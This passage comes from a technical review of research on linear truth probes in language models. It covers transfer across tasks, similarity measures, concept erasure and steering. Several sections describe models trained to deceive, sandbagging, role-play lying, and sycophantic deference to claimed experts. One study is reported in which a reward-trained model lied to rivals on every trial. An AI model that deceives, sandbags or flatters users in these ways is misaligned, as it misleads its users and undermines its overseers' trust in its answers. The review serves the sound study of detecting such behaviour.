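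Next they trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, the same kind of test Liu and colleagues used. The probe still did much worse than one trained on the seventh task. A more elaborate classifier, which passed each activation to some of 16 small neural networks, did no better. They also looked for the best weighted sum of the six tasks' directions, using data from the seventh task to choose the weights. This also fell short, so they conclude that the seventh task's direction lies outside the span of the other six.

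These failures matter to anyone using such probes to accept or reject answers. Azizian and colleagues aimed to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. An ordinary threshold accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. Their most conservative method lowered the average to 9% but accepted only 24% of correct answers, compared with 52% for the ordinary threshold.

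### How far the two studies disagree

Liu and colleagues compare their probes with chance and with the model's own judgement, while Azizian and colleagues compare theirs with a probe trained on the target task. Liu and colleagues' probe also falls short by Azizian and colleagues' standard, since adding training data from the test datasets raised the average accuracy of logistic regression from 69.2% to 79.1%.

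A simple calculation shows that a shared direction could exist even if six tasks cannot reproduce the direction of a seventh. Suppose each task's direction has length one and combines a component common to all tasks with a component of its own, perpendicular to everything else. (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that general and specific directions coexist in this way.) If the cosine between any two tasks is c, the best combination of n other tasks is their average, and its cosine with the target direction is

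c / √(c + (1 − c)/n)

When c is 0.3, this is 0.30 for one other task, 0.46 for six and 0.53 for 41. It cannot exceed √0.3, or about 0.55, because the average lacks the target's own component no matter how many tasks it includes. Six directions would therefore fail to rebuild the seventh even though all seven share a component. The calculation also suggests that six tasks provide most of the benefit of averaging, at least when the directions are this similar, so the number of datasets probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement.

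Azizian and colleagues also argue for orthogonality on the grounds that a probe trained on all seven tasks performed about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes. They reason that overlapping directions would have interfered in the sum. But directions interfere only when they point against one another. Seven identical directions would add up to a longer vector in the same direction and classify just as well, so the result is also compatible with perfect alignment.

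### Directions from fifty examples

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They gave each model a question followed by a candidate answer and scaled the activation at the last token to length one. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the correct one. They averaged these differences over up to 50 questions to get the direction for each task.

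Armstrong and colleagues compared directions for ARC-Challenge (school science questions), high-school biology questions from the MMLU exam collection, and TruthfulQA. The highest cosine for any pair in any model was 0.311, between ARC and biology in Qwen-2.5-7B. The next highest was 0.302, between ARC and TruthfulQA in Gemma-2-2B. In Llama-3.1-8B, no cosine exceeded 0.10. They conclude that models use independent subspaces for different notions of a correct answer.

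Their transfer results are less tidy. They used each direction to choose the highest-scoring answer, and compared this with choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Test and source of the direction | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, direction from ARC | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
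| Biology, direction from biology | 0.0 | +7.7 | −2.7 |
| TruthfulQA, direction from ARC | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, direction from TruthfulQA | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion), direction from ARC | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the cosine between the ARC and biology directions was below 0.16, yet the ARC direction worked far better on biology than the biology direction did. Armstrong and colleagues computed the biology direction from only 10 to 30 questions, some of them ambiguous, so the low cosine may reflect a poor estimate of that direction.

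The difference between ARC and TruthfulQA is more convincing. Both directions worked well on their own tasks, but the ARC direction recovered only a fraction of the improvement on TruthfulQA. However, TruthfulQA's wrong answers are often popular misconceptions, so its direction may partly separate cautious answers from confident ones.

### What a low cosine can show

Unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions normally have a cosine near zero. If one direction lies along the first axis, its cosine with a random vector of length one is that vector's first coordinate. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to one, so each square averages 1/d. In 4,096 dimensions, a random cosine is therefore typically about 1/64 from zero, and only about 3 in 1,000 random pairs have a cosine farther from zero than 3/64, or 0.047. Even a cosine of 0.10 in Llama-3.1-8B would be well above chance.

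The standard is too lenient for directions estimated from data, because their errors are not spread evenly over all dimensions. Ying and colleagues found that the activations they studied varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Errors spread evenly over 100 dimensions would produce cosines of around 0.1 by chance. Shuffling the labels within each dataset and recomputing the directions many times would give a better comparison.

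Estimation errors can also make two estimates of the same direction look poorly aligned. If each estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the underlying direction and their errors are independent, their cosine similarity with each other will be about 0.36.

Logistic regression adds another source of error. When activations barely vary along a coordinate, the weight on that coordinate has almost no effect on the scores, so training hardly constrains it. For example, suppose two coordinates are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. The weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, but their scores have a correlation of 0.998, so they are practically identical as classifiers.

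The Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by weighting each direction by the variance of the test data. For two probes w and v and covariance matrix Σ, it is

wᵀΣv / (√(wᵀΣw) √(vᵀΣv))

which is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, it explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The high figure is not very surprising, because a probe whose scores match those of a good probe for the target task will itself do well there. But it does show how much the ordinary cosine can miss. A correlation of 0.59, as in Azizian and colleagues' data, means that the ordinary cosine explained only 35%.

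Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Confidence Manifold* that the correctness directions for TruthfulQA and HaluEval, a collection of correct and fabricated answers, have an absolute cosine of only 0.08. Unrelated directions would give an AUROC near 0.5, but probes trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, depending on the model. At the low end of that range, the probe usually ranks fabricated answers above correct ones, so it does detect something related to correctness there.

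Sparse probes are even harder to interpret. Azizian and colleagues trained theirs with a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. If two coordinates carry the same signal, a weight of 1 on either gives the same scores and the same penalty, so which one the probe uses depends on small accidents in the training data. Two probes can then detect the same feature without sharing a coordinate. Comparing probes trained on two halves of the same dataset would show how much overlap to expect when the task is identical.

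Changing the prompt can also change a truth direction, even when the subject stays the same. Poulis and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions for the same factual statements with and without a question and "Answer:" added to the prompt. Datasets such as SQuAD and GSM8K differ in both format and subject, so a low cosine between their directions doesn't show which difference is responsible.

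### Correct answers and true statements

The label in Azizian and colleagues' data records whether a model answered correctly, and models make more mistakes on hard questions. A probe can therefore do well by detecting difficulty. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* provides direct evidence of this. Probes applied at the end of the question, before Mistral-7b-instruct had written an answer that could be true or false, predicted whether it would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.76 on TriviaQA and 0.72 on mathematics. At the answer, the AUROC rose to 0.85 and 0.92, so the later activations contained further information.

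Difficulty may well look different from task to task. A trivia question is hard if the fact is obscure, and a word problem is hard if it needs many steps. Probes that rely on difficulty could then have different directions across tasks, even in a model with one general representation of truth.

When researchers supply the answers, they decide which questions receive a wrong one, so difficulty cannot reveal the label. Joint training has worked better in such experiments. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims. They then trained on several datasets together, leaving out the one used for testing. The table gives average AUROCs:

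| Models | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on several datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Five instruction-tuned models (1B to 7B) | 0.39 to 0.66 | 0.73 to 0.91 |
| Three GPT-2 models (124M to 774M) | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.50 to 0.56 |

The GPT-2 models are smaller and not instruction-tuned, so it is unclear which difference explains their failure. In the other five models, a few datasets were enough to find a direction that transferred well, whereas Azizian and colleagues could not find one with six. The source of the answers may explain why the results differ, but the studies also used different datasets and activations. Testing answers from both sources on the same questions and the same model would show whether the source matters.

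Answer format also matters. Armstrong and colleagues used their ARC direction to choose among five answers that a model had generated for each TriviaQA question. Accuracy fell slightly, from 36.0% to 35.3%, although perfect choices would have raised it to 46.7%. They attribute the failure to the varied length and wording of the generated answers, which were quite unlike the short answers in ARC.

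Simple statements avoid many of these complications. The researchers choose whether each statement is true, the wording is uniform, and the model doesn't have to answer anything. The failure to transfer between trivia and word problems therefore doesn't contradict the successful transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations in LLaMA-2-13B. Probes trained on simple statements can also work on answers, as Bao and colleagues' probes did when they ranked correct answers to exam questions above incorrect ones.

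## General and specific truth directions side by side

Azizian and colleagues found nearly perpendicular truth directions for different tasks, while Liu and colleagues found one boundary that worked for many tasks. Ying and colleagues argue that both results can be correct. According to their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, activations contain truth directions at every level of generality. Some separate true from false in all domains, some in a few related domains, and some in only one. A probe trained on a single domain learns a mixture of these directions, and how well it transfers to other domains depends on the mixture.

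### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and they repeated key experiments on smaller Llama and Qwen models. They built one dataset for each of five kinds of truth, and two more for unusual kinds of lying:

| Set | Example labelled false or dishonest | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Water is a chemical compound with the formula CO₂ | about 1,200 |
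| Empirical | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes | about 1,200 |
| Logical | 99 < 90 | about 1,200 |
| Fictional | Captain America's real name is Tony Stark | about 1,200 |
| Ethical | "This is wrong", said of telling a jury the correct information | 4,000 |
| Sycophantic | An answer that the model changed to match an expert user's | about 4,000 |
| Expectation-inverted | A true statement, after a request to play a dishonest person | about 600 |

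Gemini-3-Pro generated the claims in the first four sets and their false versions, which it made by adding "not", changing a quantity or substituting wrong information. Ying and colleagues filtered the results by hand. They presented these claims as the assistant's reply to "Please tell me a fact.", averaged the activations over the tokens of the reply, and trained logistic regression probes at layer 33. They chose this layer and type of probe because the combination gave the best transfer among the truth types. This choice slightly favours those sets over the two lying sets.

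For the sycophantic set, they recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice science questions, then asked again as a user who claimed relevant expertise, such as a physics professorship at Stanford, and stated an answer. The model switched to the user's answer 8.5% of the time, and each switch counts as a lie. In the honest counterpart to each lie, the same user asks the same question but states the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe has to detect something like whether the model would have given this answer on its own.

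The expectation-inverted set places statements from Azaria and Mitchell after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Making a false statement follows this instruction, so false statements count as honest and true ones as lies. Ying and colleagues also used three sets from earlier work in which models deceive to achieve a goal. These involve role-play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly).

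### What failed transfer can show

All the probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on held-out examples from their own domain. Probes trained on any of the five truth types also transferred well to the other four. For example, the definitional probe reached 0.99 on empirical claims. These probes transferred less consistently to the three goal-directed sets, reaching only about 0.55 on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted sets. In the other direction, the sycophancy probe reached only 0.60 on definitional claims, and the expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the five truth types, well below chance.

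Yet a single probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a probe's failure to transfer shows only that its training did not find a general direction, which may still exist. In the work on negation, for example, a probe trained on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones even in a model that has a usable t_G.

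However, the joint probe's success is also only weak evidence that the model has a general truth feature. As in the earlier example of cities and sums, one direction can separate true from false statements in topics that share no truth feature. This can happen even with ten domains and noisy activations. Suppose the difference between the average true and false activations in each domain is 10 standard deviations long, the ten differences are perpendicular, and the noise is the same in every direction. Along the sum of the ten differences, true and false statements in each domain are still 10/√10, or 3.2, standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.99. If the differences are only 5 standard deviations long, the AUROC is 0.87.

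A probe can therefore assemble a general direction that the model never uses. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be superpositions of specific ones. Testing the joint probe on a domain left out of its training would be more informative, because there is no reason to expect an assembled direction to work there. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on a seventh, where it fell well short.

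### Why the weighted cosine predicts transfer

To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compared their directions using Mahalanobis cosine similarity, the weighted cosine introduced earlier. It depends on the test data as well as on the two probes, so the same two probes can be close for one test set and nearly opposite for another. For example, the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8. If the test data have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, their weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83. If the variances are 1 and 100 instead, it is −0.998.

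The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC. A follow-up paper, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), proves that most of this relationship follows from the definitions.

Let s be the distance between the average true and false scores of the transferred probe on the test domain, in standard deviations within each class. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2). The weighted cosine is the correlation between this probe's scores and those of a reference probe trained on the test domain. If the reference probe separates the classes very widely, its scores are almost a copy of the labels, so the weighted cosine is roughly the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the labels. With labels of 1 and −1 in equal numbers, the covariance is s/2 and the variance of the scores is 1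 + s²/4. The correlation is therefore

(s/2) / √(1 + s²/4) = s / √(4 + s²)

Both measures now depend only on s, and they level off at similar rates:

| s | Weighted cosine c | AUROC | Straight line 0.5 + c/√π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Almost any property that linear probes can read should produce a near-perfect linear fit. In the follow-up, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation for probes that classify people's gender and 94% for a mixture of sentiment, topic and reasoning tasks. The fit therefore reveals little about truth in particular, and it doesn't explain why sycophancy differs from the other domains. Computing the weighted cosine also requires labelled examples from the test domain, which could be used to measure the AUROC directly.

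The result depends on the reference probe being close to the best linear classifier. With a difference-of-means reference, the variation explained fell to 79%. The assumption of very wide separation is also less well supported than it appears. The follow-up reports separations of 88 to 478 standard deviations for the 70B model, but Ying and colleagues computed them on the data used for fitting, with fewer examples than dimensions, so overfitting probably inflated them. An AUROC of 0.999 requires a separation of only 4.4. Even at a true separation of 4, however, the slope of the line near chance would be only about a tenth lower.

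The February study also confirms that the ordinary cosine can be misleading for logistic regression probes. The cosine between probes was near zero for most pairs of domains, including some whose probes transferred almost perfectly.

### Isolating directions by removing others

Joint training finds directions that work everywhere, but finding one that works in only a single domain is harder, because a probe trained on that domain also uses whatever the domain shares with others. Ying and colleagues solved this with a procedure they call Stratified INLP. It builds on iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, removes its direction from the activations, and repeats. If u is the probe's direction scaled to length one, the removal step is

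x′ = x − (x · u)u

After this step, every activation scores zero along u, and the next probe has to find a perpendicular direction.

The stratified version works from general to specific:

1. Train a probe on all domains together, remove its direction, and repeat to obtain several general directions.
2. Do the same for smaller groups of related domains, such as the definitional, empirical and fictional sets.
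3. Once little shared information remains, train probes on one domain at a time, again removing each direction before finding the next.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading, and the next four also worked well across domains. After the shared directions were removed, most of the directions from individual domains were accurate in their own domain and near chance elsewhere. The paper's main text describes removing 14 shared directions, but an appendix figure refers to 21.

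A single truth feature can produce several accurate perpendicular directions, so finding five does not mean that the model has five general truth features. This happens because INLP removes the direction the probe used instead of the whole difference between the classes. In an earlier example with one truth axis, the class averages were at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the noise was strongly correlated. The best probe pointed along (1, −0.9) and had an AUROC above 0.999. INLP would remove that direction and leave the perpendicular one, (0.9, 1), along which true and false statements still separate with an AUROC of 0.75.

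It is also unclear what the specific directions represent. They could reflect anything that distinguishes true from false claims in only one dataset, including habits in how Gemini wrote the false definitions. Bürger and colleagues similarly attributed the separation that remained in their city statements to features that correlate with truth only within one topic.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) answers a different question. For a property with two classes, it computes

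x′ = x − δ [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where μ is the overall average, Σ the covariance and δ the difference between the class averages. The expression in the numerator measures how far an activation lies along the best classifying direction, and the formula then subtracts a matching amount along δ. Afterwards the two classes have the same average, so no linear probe can outperform a constant guess on the data used for the fit. Among all the linear edits that achieve this, LEACE changes the activations least.

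Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one truth type at a time, trained new probes on the edited activations, and tested them on every domain. Performance on the erased type fell to chance, as LEACE guarantees. The probes for the other types remained perfect in their own domains, so they did not depend on the erased information. But they now transferred to only some of the remaining domains, and which ones depended on both the erased type and the training domain. This is the most direct evidence for directions of intermediate generality, since neither one universal direction nor a set of unrelated ones would easily produce this pattern.

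Ying and colleagues also estimated how much each group of domains shares by fitting a model to all the transfer and erasure results. Groups of three to six domains had the largest estimated shares. These estimates are rough because the model treats AUROC above chance as a sum of contributions from shared directions, while AUROC actually levels off as separation grows. They therefore do not prove the paper's claim that truth is a patchwork.

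### Specific directions steer better

If the model uses a general truth direction, adding that direction to the activations should affect whether the model prefers true answers. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 factual questions, each paired with its correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured how much adding the direction changed the difference between the log probability of the correct answer and that of the wrong one.

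On average, the domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, since a rise of 0.05 makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The effects were largest where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, at about 0.10 and −0.11, and minimal where it favoured the wrong one. The domain-specific directions mainly made wrong answers less likely, whereas the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

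The comparison favours specific directions, because most of them came from sets of factual statements and the test used factual questions. The general direction also had to fit the sycophancy data, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. INLP may also be partly responsible, because it yields logistic regression directions, which Sadeghi and Becker found to steer less well than difference-of-means directions in most of their tests.

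A direction shared by several factual topics can have a large effect in a more favourable test. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) computed a difference-of-means direction from five sets of simple statements and used it to change Llama-3.1-8B's "TRUE" or "FALSE" verdicts on a sixth. The effects ranged from 0.61 to 0.83, where 0 means no change and 1 means the model becomes completely certain of the opposite verdict. But they worked with activations at the last token of the prompt, which already encode the verdict, and this may explain part of the effect.

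The steering results leave open whether the general truth direction, fitted jointly to factual claims, ethics and sycophancy, corresponds to anything the model uses.

### How post-training changes the arrangement

Chat models start as base models, which learn only to predict text, and are then post-trained to follow instructions and give helpful replies. Ying and colleagues compared the two stages. In the base versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on four of the truth types (all except the ethical one) detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 and 0.59, respectively. The probe directions for sycophancy and the other truth types were also less similar in the chat models. In the two Qwen models, this change appeared only when they constrained the size of the probes' weights much more strongly than in the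 main experiments.

The directions for ordinary facts seem to change much less. Du and colleagues trained probes on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and applied them to the instruct version. These probes were between 2.3 percentage points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than probes trained on the instruct version. Steering with the base model's direction was also about as effective as steering with the instruct model's. So post-training apparently moved sycophancy away from the other types while leaving the factual directions largely in place.

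Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports consistent evidence. Base models were generally much less swayed by misleading hints, incorrectly labelled examples and similar cues, and their activations carried much weaker signals of these cues. Even biases with similar effects on behaviour occupied different directions.

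But the kind of sycophancy in Ying and colleagues' data may not originate in post-training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. They distinguish deferring to a claim in the prompt, as in the sycophantic set, from abandoning an answer when the user objects to it. The three base models they could test on objections mostly kept their answers when the user only expressed doubt, and every post-trained model gave in more often. Every base model, however, showed deference to claims in the prompt. A professor's claim removed more of the model's lead for its original answer than an unreliable stranger's did. In 196 of 200 such comparisons, the same source had the larger effect before and after post-training.

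The Llama results fit the proposed explanation especially poorly. Post-training made models in several lineages respond much more strongly to credible sources, but Llama-3.1-8B's response stayed about the same. Ying and colleagues found a large geometric change in the same model, from 0.74 to 0.59. The geometry can evidently change without a matching change in how much a claim influences the model.

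These findings also cast doubt on whether the sycophantic answers are lies. The users in the dataset present themselves as professors and senior researchers, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct followed them more often when it was less confident. The model may have used the user's answer as evidence and come to represent it as true. If so, a truth probe that scores the new answer as true has not failed. The probes trained on the sycophantic set would then be detecting a difference between the user's answer and the one the model would have given alone, rather than falsehood.

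### When truth and the expected answer coincide

A dataset can also leave it unclear what a probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the September 2026 study whose reversed probes came up earlier, deliberately created this problem with a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite. The model replies with a letter, and the code linking letters to bits changes on every trial, so a probe cannot succeed by predicting the letter.

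With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe trained on these trials receive identical labels. *The Truth Was Never Gone* calls this perfect aliasing. Only trials with rivals can distinguish the two. Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards for deceiving rivals, lied to them on every trial. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials then had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, while a probe trained on true-bit labels from both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000.

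In four reward-trained models, the cosine between the two probes' directions was 0.53 to 0.59, so the second probe is not just a reversed copy of the first. The ambiguity does not always resolve the same way. Two other models learned to give rivals a constant answer, and their ally-trained probes still tracked the true bit, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. In another experiment, two probes were perfect on held-out ally trials from the same prompt but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. Good held-out accuracy therefore does not show what a probe measures if the test data contain the same coincidence as the training data.

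The study has several limits. The prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the input. In a variant where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, probes stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only at deeper layers, but the models lied less consistently. The probes trained on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many examples. Although the more accurate direction read the bit perfectly, steering the model that always lied along it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at any tested layer and strength.

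The same coincidence occurs in the ordinary truth sets of Ying and colleagues. After "Please tell me a fact.", a true statement is also the reply that the user expects. Suppose a model represents literal truth along one axis and compliance with the request along another. The difference between honest and dishonest items is (1, 1) in the ordinary sets. In the expectation-inverted set, honest items are false but comply with the request, so the difference is (−1, 1). These differences are perpendicular, so a probe trained on ordinary facts would perform at chance on the inverted set, which is close to the observed 0.55. A probe trained on both would point along (0, 1), so it would work on both sets by detecting compliance and ignoring truth.

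This model predicts equally poor transfer in both directions, but with real activations the probe trained on the inverted set scored 0.28 on ordinary claims, so it may have partly tracked literal truth with the labels reversed. The example still shows that a direction can work in every domain and represent something other than truth. Relabelling the inverted set by literal truth and retraining the joint probe would help test this. If the new probe worked equally well, the activations would contain both a truth direction and a compliance direction, and the choice of labels would determine which one the probe found.

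## True and false as separate directions, and sets of directions that change answers

A probe with only two classes cannot show whether a model represents falsity as anything more than the opposite of truth. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) added a third class of statements, neither true nor false, and found that the directions for "true" and "false" were no longer opposite. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) used only true and false statements and found up to five perpendicular directions that each changed a model's answers. Neither result depends on negation, which reveals the polarity-sensitive direction t_P. But both have simpler explanations than extra dimensions of truth.

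### What a two-class probe assumes

If a two-class linear probe uses the score s = w·x + b for truth, a probe for falsity would use the score −s and the direction −w. The cosine between the two directions is therefore −1 for any activations. Logistic regression has the same symmetry, since the probability of "false" is 1 − σ(s) = σ(−s).

This leaves no obvious score for statements the model knows nothing about. A probability of 0.5 could mean that the model lacks the relevant knowledge or, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out, that the probe is bad at reading the model's knowledge. A statement about an unknown city could also receive a probability near 0 or 1, because nothing in the training data determines where such statements fall along w.

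Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented names to create statements that no model could have learned about. They generated the names with a program that had learned which groups of letters follow one another in real names, then discarded any city or country name that matched a database entry or closely resembled a real place in a web search. All three of their datasets contain affirmative and negated statements.

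| Dataset | Statements | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 7,252 | The city of Mâcon is located in France | The city of Dharān is located in Ecuador | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate |
| Medical indications | 6,903 | PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors | Zolpidem is indicated for the treatment of angina | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia |
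| Word definitions | 8,500 | Corsage is a synonym of a nosegay | Towner is not a type of a resident | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging |

They tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

### Training on every token

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method, sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), reads the activation of every token in a statement, not just the last. It treats these activations as a bag, and only the bag has a label. A bag counts as positive if at least one of its tokens carries the signal. For the is-true probe, true statements are positive bags, and false and invented statements are negative ones. Training has three stages:

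1. Fit a support vector machine (SVM) to the bags. Every token in a negative bag should score −1 or less. In a positive bag of n tokens, only the average score matters, and it should be at least (2 − n)/n, which is the average when one token scores 1 and the rest score −1. For ten tokens, this is −0.8.
2. Score every token in the positive bags. Label a token positive if it is among the top-scoring fraction and also belongs to the part of the statement that settles its truth value, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". Label all other tokens negative.
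3. Discard the bags and fit an ordinary SVM to the individual tokens with their new labels.

The is-false and is-neither probes go through the same stages, and a final step turns the three scores into probabilities. The method can also abstain. It applies conformal prediction, which uses held-out statements to construct a set of possible labels that contains the correct one at least 90% of the time. The method gives an answer only if the set has exactly one label.

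Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance. The table gives averages over the 16 models when sAwMIL had to classify every statement:

| Trained on | Cities | Medical | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Medical | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

Transfer is clearly better than chance, but the coefficient combines all three classes. The same kind of program generated the invented names in every dataset, so part of the transfer may come from recognising invented names.

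Probes trained only on true and false statements did considerably worse, even when conformal prediction allowed them to abstain. They often labelled invented statements true or false with confidence. This comparison puts them at a disadvantage, because their training data included no invented statements and conformal prediction guarantees its error rate only for data like the calibration data. An ordinary SVM trained on all three classes is a fairer comparison. It performed about as well as sAwMIL when both used only the last token, but worse when both used the whole statement.

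### Why a third class makes the directions less opposed

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the is-true and is-false directions were not exact opposites for either method. The pair had an effective rank of 1.93 for sAwMIL and 1.73 for the SVM. They concluded that truth and falsity span a subspace of more than one dimension.

Ordinary rank is not very informative here, because it is 2 for any two vectors that are not exactly parallel or opposite. Effective rank takes account of how evenly the vectors spread over the dimensions. On the usual definition, two directions of length one with cosine c have singular values √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). Dividing these by their sum gives two proportions, p and q, and the effective rank is

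exp(−p ln p − q ln q)

The effective rank is 1 for opposite directions and 2 for perpendicular ones, but it rises steeply as the directions begin to move away from opposite. The SVM's effective rank of 1.73 corresponds to a cosine of about −0.82, or an angle of 145 degrees, so its directions were still close to opposite. The sAwMIL figure of 1.93 corresponds to a cosine of about −0.5, or 120 degrees.

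A third class can produce such angles even if true and false statements differ along one line. Suppose the average true activation is at (1, 0), the average false one at (−1, 0), and the average invented one at (0, h). The first coordinate records truth, and the second might record whether the names are unfamiliar. Now find each direction by subtracting the average of the other two classes:

is-true: (1, 0) − (−0.5, h/2) = (1.5, −h/2)

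is-false: (−1, 0) − (0.5, h/2) = (−1.5, −h/2)

Both directions tilt away from the invented statements, because both probes have to reject them. Their cosine is

(h² − 9) / (h² + 9)

| h | Cosine | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.8 | 1.75 |
| 1.73 | −0.5 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |

When h is √3, or about 1.73, the three averages are equally far apart and the effective rank is 1.93, the same as for sAwMIL. An SVM fitted to these three points would find the same two directions. One would therefore expect this figure from any three equally separated classes, such as statements about cities, medicines and words.

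In this example, the directions are opposite only when the invented statements lie midway between the true and false ones. The finding is therefore about the position of the invented statements, and "Staakess" probably differs from real city names in more than having an intermediate truth value.

The sAwMIL directions may be less opposed than the SVM's for a similar reason. The is-true and is-false probes of sAwMIL must also reject all ordinary tokens, such as "the" and "city", which gives the two directions another shared component. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead suggest that the better probe captures the geometry more accurately.

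Some further tests would help to separate these explanations. For sAwMIL, leaving out the third class would show how much the ordinary tokens contribute. The same test would be uninformative for the SVM, because its directions would become opposite by construction. Another test could replace the invented statements with something irrelevant to truth, such as questions. If the effective rank stayed near 1.93, that number would be weak evidence of how models represent falsity. A third class with familiar names would also help, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest testing statements about events after a model's training.

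Their steering experiment doesn't settle the matter. They took incomplete statements such as "The city of Riga is in", moved the last activation forwards or backwards along a direction, and compared the effect on the correct ending with the effect on a random one. The is-true direction from sAwMIL had an average standardised effect of 0.439, compared with 0.155 for the plain difference of means. The direction from TTPD, which Bürger and colleagues designed for true and false statements only, had an effect of 0.411, so allowing for a third class made little difference. These are averages of absolute values, so a direction that favoured the correct ending in one model and disfavoured it in another would appear effective in both. The comparison also leaves out the is-false direction, so it gives no evidence that falsity has a separate effect on what the model writes.

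### Relabelling invented and fictional statements as true

In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used the same datasets and sAwMIL to study how the boundary around truth moves when the definition of truth changes. They added statements about fictional places, medicines and words, such as one placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. These are not true of the real world, but models have probably encountered many of the names. They first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then relabelled either the invented or the fictional statements as true, retrained the probe, and compared the two boundaries.

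Relabelling changes the probe but not the model's activations. If there were only true, false and invented statements, the new probe would separate false statements from the other two classes. This is the is-false task with the labels swapped, so the new direction would be the is-false direction reversed. In the example with equally spaced averages, it would be rotated 60 degrees from the original is-true direction, giving a cosine of 0.5. The relabelling experiment and the effective rank therefore measure much the same thing, although they don't correspond exactly because Dies and colleagues' data include additional classes.

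In the November 2025 version of the study, which covered 16 models, relabelling invented statements changed up to 40% of the probe's truth judgements, with the largest effects on word definitions. Relabelling fictional statements, which use familiar names, changed at most 8.2%. This difference is what one would expect if the extra direction mostly reflects unfamiliarity. But there were also more invented statements than fictional ones, so relabelling them changed more of the training data. The word definitions included 3,500 invented, 2,448 fictional and 2,469 true statements, and the cities included 1,752 invented and 700 fictional ones.

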